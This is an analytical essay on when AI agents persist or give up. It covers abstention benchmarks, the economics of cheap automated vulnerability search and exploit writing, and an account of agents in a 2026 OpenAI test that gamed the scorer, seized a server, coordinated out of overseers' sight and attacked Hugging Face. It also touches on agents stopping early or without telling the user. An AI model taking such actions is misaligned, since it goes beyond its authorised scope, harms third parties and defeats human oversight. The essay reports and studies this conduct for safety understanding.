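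Sometimes the right response is to say that a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,188 questions, half of which were unanswerable ones such as how many eggs tigers lay. Access to a search tool raised the share of answerable questions the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions on which they declined to give a definite answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

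These models kept searching for an answer that didn't exist and then gave one anyway, so in a sense they were both too persistent and too hasty. This was partly because of the documents they found. People rarely write pages to correct obvious falsehoods, such as the idea that tigers lay eggs, and only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. The models declined to answer 89–99% of the time when every relevant document gave such a sign, but only 16–20% of the time when every one seemed to support an answer.

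Any rule that counts failures has trouble with impossible questions, because a search for an answer may not look like a failure. A plausible but misleading document can make an avenue seem more promising rather than less. Xie and colleagues found that better prompts raised the share of unanswerable questions that models declined from about 50% to between 60% and 63%, but the models then got slightly fewer of the answerable ones right.

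Agents that can change things face a similar choice, with more at stake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. Across all the models, agents did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting (79.0% against 76.5%).

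Agents often carried on despite having the evidence they needed to stop, as Zhang and colleagues' agents did. Some reasons to stop appeared only while the agent was working, for example when a tool failed or two records disagreed. In 74% of the cases where agents wrongly went ahead on such tasks, they had already seen the warning in a tool's output.

Other agents stopped without clearly telling the user. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but also didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the user may not realise that the task needs attention.

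### How much price explains

The amount an agent is charged for an attempt can't explain both persisting too long and stopping too soon, because the same model can do both when the charge is the same. Searches were free to Qwen3-32B in both modes, but it usually ran out of actions with reasoning off and answered early with reasoning on. The agents that most clearly persisted too long were models with a broken tool and no reasoning mode, and models that Lin and colleagues found overrating their chances. Those that stopped too soon included the reasoning model and agents that had to decide for themselves whether a job was finished.

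A model that responded to price would search less as searches became more expensive. Zhang and colleagues stated only one price, so their experiment can't show how much persistence changes as the price falls. A better test would charge 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 points per search on the same questions, with the same deadline. At 0.5 points, even a search guaranteed to lead to the right answer would use up half the reward, so an agent that still waited for the last action would clearly be ignoring the price.

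There is better evidence that agents use whatever allowance they get. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make on each question from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven. After that, the cost of each correct response kept rising, and the model became less likely to recognise an unanswerable question. If an operator raises the limit because tokens have become cheaper, the agent may therefore search for longer and judge less well when to give up, even if it never considers the price.

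## What cheap attempts do to the coverage of an attack surface

Searching for security flaws suits a persistent agent because one success can justify thousands of failed attempts. Attackers and defenders can both run such searches, and researchers were asking which side has the advantage long before agents could run them.

### Why attackers left most weak targets alone

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, gave a numerical example in 2001 of why attack is easier than defence. A large program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to turn up on average. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who has to stop him, gets ten million hours a year from experts and partner agencies. Some bug or other turns up every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year and Brian about 10,000. But the chance that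 Brian has found Paddy's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the stated rates imply the lower figures, which make the point more strongly.)

Anderson considered three things that might help Brian, the defender. First, if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100 times as much testing to find one that does. Paddy could recruit 100 helpers to do that testing, and an attacker with agents could run 100 copies instead. Second, one fix might remove a whole class of bugs. Third, the part of the system that security depends on might be small enough for Brian to find every bug in it.

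Suppose agents make both sides' testing a thousand times as fast, and someone fixes each bug as soon as Brian finds it. The number of bugs that only Paddy knows about rises to about 37 after five weeks, then falls close to zero by the end of the year because Brian finds Paddy's bugs faster than Paddy can replace them. At the original speed, the rise alone would take a century. In this example, faster search helps the attacker first and the defender later. That result depends on all the bugs being equally hard to find and on someone fixing the ones Brian reports. Anderson doubted that anyone would fix them, and expected Brian to send Microsoft so many reports that it would filter them out.

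Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though attacks seem easy. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that this is because a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average, not just in some cases. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

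Herley says in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that cost is the main limit on attackers. Some attacks, such as spam, can reach twice as many people for hardly any more money. Most attacks need separate work on each target, so the attacker has to pick out the few profitable ones. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

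Wealth is one such sign. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, so an attacker who has to work on each victim ignores the vast majority.

Cheap attempts weaken this protection. If each attack costs $50 and a success brings in $1,000, an attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. At $5 an attack, the sign needs to be only 50 times as common among paying targets as among everyone else. At ten cents, the attacker doesn't need a sign, because attacking people at random breaks even.

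Many people therefore had protection they had never paid for and may not have known about. The table gives examples from Herley's work and shows how the same reasoning applies to agents.

| Example | What held attackers back | Effect of cheap attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A password based on a pet's name | Learning the name cost more than the average account was worth | Weaker protection |
| Security questions about someone's past | An attacker had to research each person | Weaker protection |
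| Confidence tricks that need a long exchange | Each victim took hours of work | Weaker protection |
| Spying on a screen from nearby | The attacker had to be there | Little change |
| Stolen bank passwords | Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need people to move the money on | Little change |

### How coverage grows with attempts

Suppose an attacker makes k attempts on each of many targets, and each attempt on target i succeeds with probability pᵢ. The target survives if every attempt fails, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. If the probabilities are all equal, the share of targets that survive falls exponentially with k. When each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 13% of targets survive 100 attempts, and about two in a billion survive 1,000.

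Real targets differ from one another, and this changes the shape of the curve. In 2024, one group of researchers gave language models many independent tries at mathematics problems, and another made many attempts to get past models' safety training. Both found that the share of failures fell as a power law in the number of attempts k, roughly Ak^(−b), which is far slower than an exponential. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that failure fell exponentially on each problem taken alone, and that the power law appeared only in the average across problems.

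They proved that this happens when there are enough very hard problems. If the density of success probabilities near zero is close to Cp^(b−1), then after many attempts the share unsolved is approximately

CΓ(b)k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies a density of this kind. The easy problems soon drop out, and the ones that remain have such small chances of success that they last for a very long time.

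The next table compares targets that all have a 2% chance per attempt with targets whose chances average 2% but vary according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 24.5 (so b = 0.5).

| Attempts per target | Unbroken, equal chances | Unbroken, unequal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 84% |
| 100 | 13% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002% | 15% |
| 10,000 | effectively none | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | effectively none | 1.6% |

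When some targets are harder to break than others, an attacker is still breaking new ones after 10,000 attempts on each. How many more the late attempts break depends on the hardest targets. Llama 3 8B, a small model in the 2024 experiments, had no very hard targets. The researchers got past its safety training on every request within their limit on attempts, and their failure rate fell faster than any power law as attempts increased.

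The price of an attempt determines how long an attacker keeps trying a target. In the unequal case, a target that has survived k attempts has an average chance of 0.5/(25 + k) of falling to the next one. If breaking a target is worth $10,000, the attacker should give up once that chance times $10,000 falls to the cost of an attempt.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts before giving up on a target | Share of targets broken |
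|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 | 30% |
| $10 | 475 | 78% |
| $1 | 4,975 | 93% |
| $0.10 | 49,975 | 98% |

The share of targets left unbroken, which falls from 70% at the top of the table to 2% at the bottom, corresponds to Brown's giving-up density. If every target had a known 2% chance of breaking on each attempt, the attacker would break all of them at any of these prices, because each attempt would be worth $200. Cheaper attempts raise coverage here only because targets differ and the attacker can't tell the hard ones from the easy ones in advance.

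### The rising cost of the next flaw

Work on *fuzzing* seems to suggest the opposite. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. Each time the number of machines doubled, they found roughly the same number of extra flaws, so the number of machines needed to find each new flaw grew exponentially.

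Böhme and Falk give an example in which Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and finds five critical bugs in a month. Once Google has fixed those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most another five in a month. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling the timing of real runs, and they assumed that machines shared their discoveries without any overhead. Real searches would therefore need even more machines.

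The two results are compatible. In the unequal case above, each doubling of attempts eventually breaks about 29% fewer targets than the doubling before it. Fuzzing did better, with each doubling finding about as many flaws as the last. Böhme and Falk reproduced this pattern in a simulation by assuming equal numbers of flaws in each band of difficulty, with flaws in each band half as likely to be found as those in the band before. Late attempts still find flaws, but each flaw takes many more attempts than the last.

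Each time the price of an attempt halves, a searcher with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts and finds the same number of additional flaws. If the searcher finds ten more flaws after a tenfold price cut, finding 20 more would take a hundredfold cut.

Finding known flaws again takes much less computing power than finding new ones, because twice as many machines find them in half the time. This favours attackers who look for published flaws in unpatched systems.

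A better search method can help far more than extra machines. Böhme and Falk asked other security researchers to comment on their findings, and one replied that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the resources needed by orders of magnitude. Another concluded that fuzzing everything a little is a lucrative way to find the easy flaws. Similarly, *The Industrial Age of Hacking* found that human teams were more effective when they searched broadly across targets first.

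### Estimating whether another attempt is worthwhile

A searcher can estimate the chance that the next attempt will find a new flaw without knowing how many remain. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is the number of flaws found exactly once, divided by the number of attempts.

To see why it works, suppose each attempt turns up one item, and turns up item i with probability pᵢ. After n attempts, the expected number of items seen exactly once is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all items. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the probability that the nth attempt turns up an item that the first n − 1 missed.

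Ecologists use the estimate to judge how many species they have yet to see, and Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing. Böhme fuzzed an image-handling program for a week and counted the paths that inputs took through its code. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared only once in 63.6 million inputs, so about one input in 142,000 would find a new path, or roughly one path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared only once in 124.8 million inputs, and a new path would take about 15 minutes.

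The fuzzer displayed the time since the last new path, which was a poor guide to how often it was finding new paths. It showed about 18 minutes at the earlier point, when new paths were still common, and 31 seconds at the later one, when they had become rare.

If a program has not crashed during testing, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). The tester can stop when that bound is low enough, or when the estimate multiplied by the value of a new find is less than the cost of an attempt. The second rule uses the same comparison as the Bayesian stopping model, but the tester doesn't need to know any success rates beforehand. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* adds other factors to the calculation, including the cost of handling each bug and the cost of responding later to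 bugs that testing would have caught.

A related formula estimates the total number of paths from how many have been seen exactly once and exactly twice. It put Böhme's coverage at 78% after 12 hours and 98% after 24. By the end of the week the estimated total was 5,408 paths, which would make the true figures about 91% and 94%. The first estimate was therefore too low and the second too high, so a tester who stopped after a day would have missed about 300 paths.

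An operator could use the same method to decide when to stop paying for agent runs. Suppose 1,000 runs at $20 each find 40 different flaws, and 25 of those flaws turn up in only one run each. About one further run in 40 should then find something new, so the next new flaw would cost about $800. If only two of the flaws had turned up in a single run, the next new one would cost about $10,000. The estimate works only if different runs are free to find the same flaws. If the harness gives every agent a different part of the program, almost every flaw will turn up only once, even if few remain undiscovered.

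### Why repeated runs of one model overlap

The Good–Turing estimate covers only what the searcher can find. Böhme notes that a fuzzer's statistics give no information about inputs it can't generate. An AI model may likewise never look for some kinds of flaw, however many times it runs.

Copies of a model share the same training, and often the same instructions, so they tend to try the same approaches. If one fails on a target, the others are more likely to fail on it too. In the example with unequal chances, 15% of targets survive 1,000 attempts by one model. In another 1,000 attempts, the same model would break only 29% of those survivors. A different model of equal ability would break 85% of them if a target's difficulty for one model were unrelated to its difficulty for the other. Real models share much of their training data, so switching models would probably break between 29% and 85%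 of the survivors.

Anthropic's security researchers asked each agent to focus on a different file, which made the agents less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). They also had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and started with the highest-rated files.

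Overlap can help a defender. In Anderson's example, Paddy, the attacker, wins because he and Brian, the defender, find different bugs. If both sides used the same model in the same way, a defender that searched first and fixed everything it found would remove most of the bugs the attacker would have found.

### What agent searches have cost and found

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran it about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The runs uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but that figure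 is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The OpenBSD search looks like a low-yield search that became worthwhile as attempts got cheaper. If only one run in 1,000 finds a flaw, and each attempt takes $2,000 worth of an expert's time, the search costs $2 million. At $20 an attempt, it costs $20,000, which a company or a small government agency could easily pay. But the result doesn't show whether lower price or greater skill made the difference, because an older model might have missed the flaw no matter how many times it ran.

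Skill clearly mattered more in FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video. Researchers had already fuzzed it with millions of random files, each far cheaper to test than an agent run, but had missed a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview later found. Carlini and colleagues don't consider that flaw critical. Several hundred runs, costing about $10,000 in total, also found several other important flaws.

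In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If both models made the same number of attempts at the same price per attempt, Mythos Preview's greater skill alone cut the average cost of an exploit by about 99%.

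In another comparison, each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. The researchers graded the resulting crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten targets. Neither model could retry a starting point after failing, so persistence across runs can't explain the difference.

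*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) gives better evidence for the effect of a larger budget. Heelan had found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript, and asked agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for it under six sets of conditions. Each made ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 a run with Opus 4.5. They produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six sets and Opus 4.5 under four.

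The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could keep getting results by spending more, and the limit was eventually the budget, not the models. But QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, so the same spending might achieve much less there.

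Heelan argues that tokens can replace expert labour when an agent can search without help and check its own success quickly and accurately. Exploit writing meets both conditions, and success is easy to check because the agent only has to test whether the exploit does something the target is supposed to prevent.

Price alone made the difference most clearly in the smart-contract search described earlier, which would have lost money at a slightly higher price.

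### Who gains from cheaper search

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end, as they did with fuzzing. Fuzzing is now a routine part of making software safer, although it also helped attackers, as people had feared. A developer who runs the search before releasing a program can remove flaws before attackers have a chance to find them. A fix also protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw usually keeps it secret.

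Defenders have started to use this advantage. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 of the bugs addressed in Firefox 150, and that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026.

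But when Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic was paying outside experts to check the most serious reports before it sent them on, partly to avoid overwhelming the software's maintainers.

Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of producing possible findings from the costs of checking them, showing that they matter, and preparing, reviewing and releasing fixes. Suppose 1,000 runs at $20 each produce 100 reports, half of them genuine. If each report takes four hours to check and each genuine flaw takes ten hours to fix, at $100 an hour, each fixed flaw costs $2,200. If agent runs became ten times cheaper, that cost would fall only to $1,840. An attacker's costs would fall by a much larger percentage if a program could do the checking and the attacker didn't need to fix anything.

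Attackers still have to get past further defences and turn access into money, though. They also have alternatives to finding new flaws, so cheaper search may change little for an attacker who can already buy a password. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which 20% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw and 22% with attackers abusing login details.

A fix doesn't protect a system until its owner installs it. Publishing the fix can increase the risk in the meantime, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview writing exploits for flaws that were public but not yet widely patched. Defenders have to install the fix on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed.

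In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek disputes that AI is turning the discovery of flaws into a commodity. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws and so gains if customers believe that ordinary models aren't enough. Vlcek accepts that easy flaws have lost most of their value, but argues that better tools make the remaining flaws more valuable, because everyone who uses the same few models gets the same findings and a flaw is worth most when only one party knows about it.

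Vlcek's main evidence is the price of exploits. Brokers' highest offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and are now $7 million to $9 million. Vlcek also says that different tools find sets of flaws that barely overlap, even in identical code. If so, a defender who uses only one tool will miss flaws that an attacker could find with another tool.

But prices are weak evidence about the cost of finding flaws. Pesoli and colleagues point out that brokers pay for exclusive, reliable exploits, which often combine several flaws, rather than for bugs alone. Industry participants attributed rising prices to better-protected products, which take longer to break. The cost of finding a typical flaw could therefore collapse while the best phone exploits got more expensive.

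Vlcek's own examples suggest that most organisations should worry about more ordinary flaws, such as the common kind that exposed thousands of organisations through MOVEit, a file-transfer product. Attackers could do a lot of damage by using cheap search on such software, even if they never find a $9 million phone exploit.

Layered defences are another exception to the saying that an attacker needs only one flaw. Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* lists measures that help without removing any flaws, such as isolating parts of a program so that an attacker has to combine several flaws. If a search gets through each of two independent layers 20% of the time, it gets through both 4% of the time. If cheaper attempts raise the success rate for each layer to 80%, it gets through both 64% of the time, so the extra layer helps much less. Mythos Preview has already combined four flaws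 in one browser exploit.

### What makes an attacker give up

Defenders can't raise the price of computing, but they can make attempts on their own systems more expensive. Herley notes that even a small charge per attempt would stop an attack from scaling, an idea that others had proposed against spam. An ordinary user who makes a few attempts would hardly notice the charge, while an attacker would pay it thousands of times. Limits on the number of attempts work in a similar way, but they take up the attacker's time instead of money.

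In the earlier example with unequal targets, an attacker paying ten cents per attempt gave up on a target after about 50,000 failures and broke 98% of the targets. With a charge of $10 per attempt, the attacker would give up after about 470 failures and break 78%. Most targets would still fall because many were easy. Charges protect the hard targets, so they work best alongside fixes for the easy flaws.

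None of this affects a search on the attacker's own computers. Anyone can download open-source software and test it without paying a charge or being seen. Heelan therefore distinguishes work that an agent can finish offline from work that it has to do inside the victim's network, where a wrong move can get it thrown out and end the search for good. Heelan's experiments were all offline, so they are weaker evidence of how well agents would do under that threat.

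The risk of detection matters most on avenues where attempts rarely succeed. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that the defender will notice and permanently shut the attacker out. An attacker whose attempts succeed 10% of the time has a 92% chance of getting in before being shut out. If attempts succeed only 0.1% of the time, that chance drops to 9%, even if the attacker can make unlimited attempts. A defender who watches closely can therefore remove much of the advantage of being able to try many times.

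Detection costs an attacker money but doesn't stop them permanently if they can return under a new identity. If each detection wastes $500 worth of accounts and equipment, a 1% risk of detection adds $5 to the cost of every attempt. In the earlier example, the ten-cent attacker would then give up after about 950 failures and break 84% of targets. The added cost has this effect only if the attacker's agent takes it into account.

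Defenders can also lower the yield by setting up decoys. Herley suggests creating realistic fake bank accounts to waste attackers' effort. If one account in 10,000 is worth attacking, adding nine fakes for every real account lowers that to one in 100,000. An attacker who earns $1,000 per success would then break even on random attacks at one cent each instead of ten.

Decoys cost the most to attackers who give up too late. Suppose there are two unbreakable decoys for every real target, and the ten-cent attacker still makes about 50,000 attempts before leaving each one. The decoys cost that attacker about $10,000 per real target, for an overall loss of about $430. An attacker who knows about the decoys should give up on each target after about 2,400 failures. That attacker would still make a good profit, but would break 90% of the real targets instead of 98%.

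The agents that kept querying a broken search tool might do badly against such decoys, but an attacker could add a harness rule that makes them give up sooner.

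## How long effort on a blocked task can lead agents out of bounds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and nearly all the tasks they discussed with each other were ones no model had solved. This makes the incident useful evidence about what agents do when they keep working on a blocked task. But these agents also had fewer safeguards than usual, a poorly isolated test environment and a way to contact each other, so persistence is only one possible cause.

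### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test that Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe in *ExploitGym*. Its 898 tasks are all built from real software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each task gives the agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a secret string, the "flag". Wang and colleagues' scoring also requires the agent to use the flaw it was given, which an AI judge checks by reading the record of the run.

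Some of the tasks are impossible because not every flaw can support an attack. Nobody knows exactly how many, because not every task has a worked solution. OpenAI found that across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the test's creators put the impossible share at 30–40%. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI ran the test without the judge, so an agent could pass an "impossible" task by finding a different flaw in the same program.

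Agents often did this in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, which gave seven models up to two hours per task.

| Model | Average minutes per task | Flags from the given flaw | Flags obtained another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 120 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 102 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 104 | 54 | 11 |
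| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 4 | 7 |

Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging that a flaw couldn't support an attack. It spent about a fifth as long on each task as Opus 4.6 and solved about half as many. It got a flag by an unintended route only twice, compared with 21 times for Opus 4.6. That fits the idea that giving up sooner keeps an agent on the intended route. Across all seven models, though, time spent is a poor predictor of how often a model gets flags by unintended routes. GLM-5.1 worked the longest, but GPT-5.5 got flags that way about 13 times as often. The table counts only successful attempts, so a less skilled model may have tried unintended routes just as often.

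Longer runs helped some models much more than others. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark. Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks within half an hour and almost none after that. During the remaining five and a half hours, it had very little chance of success but could still leave its authorised scope.

### What happened in July

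Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other was by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they caught those agents making mistakes.

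Both accounts have drawn criticism. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, which makes its explanations hard to check. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the terms OpenAI set for the outside investigators.

According to OpenAI, the trouble started on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach without internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned for a long time, then tried and failed to get outside access through a server that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving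 their own. In late June, agents took control of the server, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, intending each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a new message board on the rebuilt server and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, gaining control of parts of the company's production systems and copying four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained both to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off.

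The agent that founded the main board had an impossible task. It concluded that the flaw it had been given had no effect on the rest of the program, then asked other agents for ideas. The agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, which took less than four hours according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026).

They could have submitted those flags on the first night and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI wasn't using a judge, but the agents didn't know that and spent days looking for ways to fool one. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. As the section on training explained, an agent that can't tell whether its work will pass has a reason to keep going if its reward doesn't fall as it takes longer.

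### Why they kept going

OpenAI concluded that persistence can amplify misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. Its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and over time they often turned to out-of-bounds methods. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to take part. OpenAI, quoted in Reece (2026), says some agents pursued "increasingly risky" strategies as they used more reasoning effort.

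The agents did give up on some approaches. The agent that started the message board was right to drop the flaw it had been given once it saw that the flaw wouldn't help. But it kept working on the task, and most of the remaining approaches were forbidden, so dropping the flaw sooner might only have led it to the board earlier.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the attack mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, although early coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. They had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives were hard to tell apart, and the investigators didn't check the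 classifications closely. The difference matters for persistence because an agent looking for an answer can stop once it finds one, but these agents already had the answer and were looking for reassurance that it would count.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their authorised scope. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part because it considered the attack malicious. A third asked the board for permission to email a real researcher, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what agents did. In all the transcripts, the investigators found at most six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where an agent tried to.

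These agents therefore seem to have known where the limit was and decided that a blocked task justified crossing it. Better instructions about scope might not have stopped them, because the ExploitGym instructions already said to use only the flaw provided, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that rule.

Activity fell sharply after about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at once. All 11 of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process ended the runs. If so, the drop suggests the attack depended on agents still having time to work. But the agents had found little of use through the attack by then, so some might have lost interest anyway.

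The work continued after the runs ended because agents had left behind notes and tools that other agents could use. The board's founder had already handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model used material left from the earlier activity to regain control of the software server.

### How much time alone could explain

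Agents with impossible tasks may dominate the message board simply because their tasks never end. A simple model, using illustrative numbers rather than data from the incident, shows how large this effect could be.

Suppose that 22% of tasks are impossible and that agents solve the others at a rate of one per hour. Any agent that is still working leaves its scope at a rate of 0.05 per hour, whichever kind of task it has. An agent on an impossible task never finishes, so the chance that it has crossed by time T is

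1 − e^(−xT),

where x is the hourly crossing rate. After 24 hours, this is 70%.

On a solvable task, the agent may finish before it crosses. If s is the solving rate, the chance that it has crossed by time T is

[x/(s + x)] × [1 − e^(−(s + x)T)],

which comes to 4.8% after 24 hours. Out of 1,000 agents, the 220 with impossible tasks would produce about 154 crossings, and the 780 with solvable tasks about 37. Impossible tasks would therefore account for about 81% of crossings, although an hour of work on one is no riskier than an hour on any other. An agent with an impossible task spends an average of 14 hours at risk, compared with 57 minutes for one with a solvable task.

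So time alone can produce much of the pattern OpenAI found, but the result depends heavily on how long solvable tasks take and how long the agents run.

| Average time to solve a solvable task | Crossing rate per hour | Length of run | Crossed on impossible tasks | Crossed on solvable tasks | Share of crossings from impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.05 | 24 hours | 70% | 4.8% | 81% |
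| 1 hour | 0.01 | 72 hours | 51% | 1.0% | 94% |
| 10 hours | 0.05 | 24 hours | 70% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 hours | 0.023 if impossible, 0.001 if solvable | 24 hours | 42% | 0.9% | 93% |

Two very different sets of assumptions give results close to OpenAI's 93%. If solvable tasks take an hour and runs last three days, the extra time agents spend on impossible tasks explains the whole figure. If solvable tasks take ten hours and runs last one day, an agent with an impossible task has to be 23 times as likely to go out of bounds in any given hour as an agent with a solvable one. In that case, being blocked changes how the agent behaves as well as how long it works.

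The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5's successful runs took an average of 50 minutes, which supports the one-hour assumption. But the model solved only 120 tasks within the two-hour limit, and the average excludes the rest. OpenAI's models had at some point solved 700, so a typical solvable task probably takes one agent much longer than an hour. The 93% may also be the wrong figure to match, because it counts tasks that came up on the board, not agents that left their scope.

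The link with reasoning effort is ambiguous for the same reason. In the first version of the model, an agent with an impossible task has a 5% chance of crossing if it works for one hour and a 70% chance if it works for 24, even though its willingness to break rules never changes. To show that long effort makes agents less careful, OpenAI would need evidence that the crossing rate *per hour* rises during a run, which it could check in its own records.

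### Other explanations

OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools couldn't set one. The agent explored its surroundings, gained control it wasn't meant to have, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and other forms of cheating became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Training may therefore have raised the hourly crossing rate before the July test began.

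This explanation is hard to separate from persistence because the agent could have learned from the same episodes both to keep going and to treat a forbidden route as acceptable. An agent that gave up on the social media task would have earned nothing, while one that kept looking until it found a forbidden route earned full marks.

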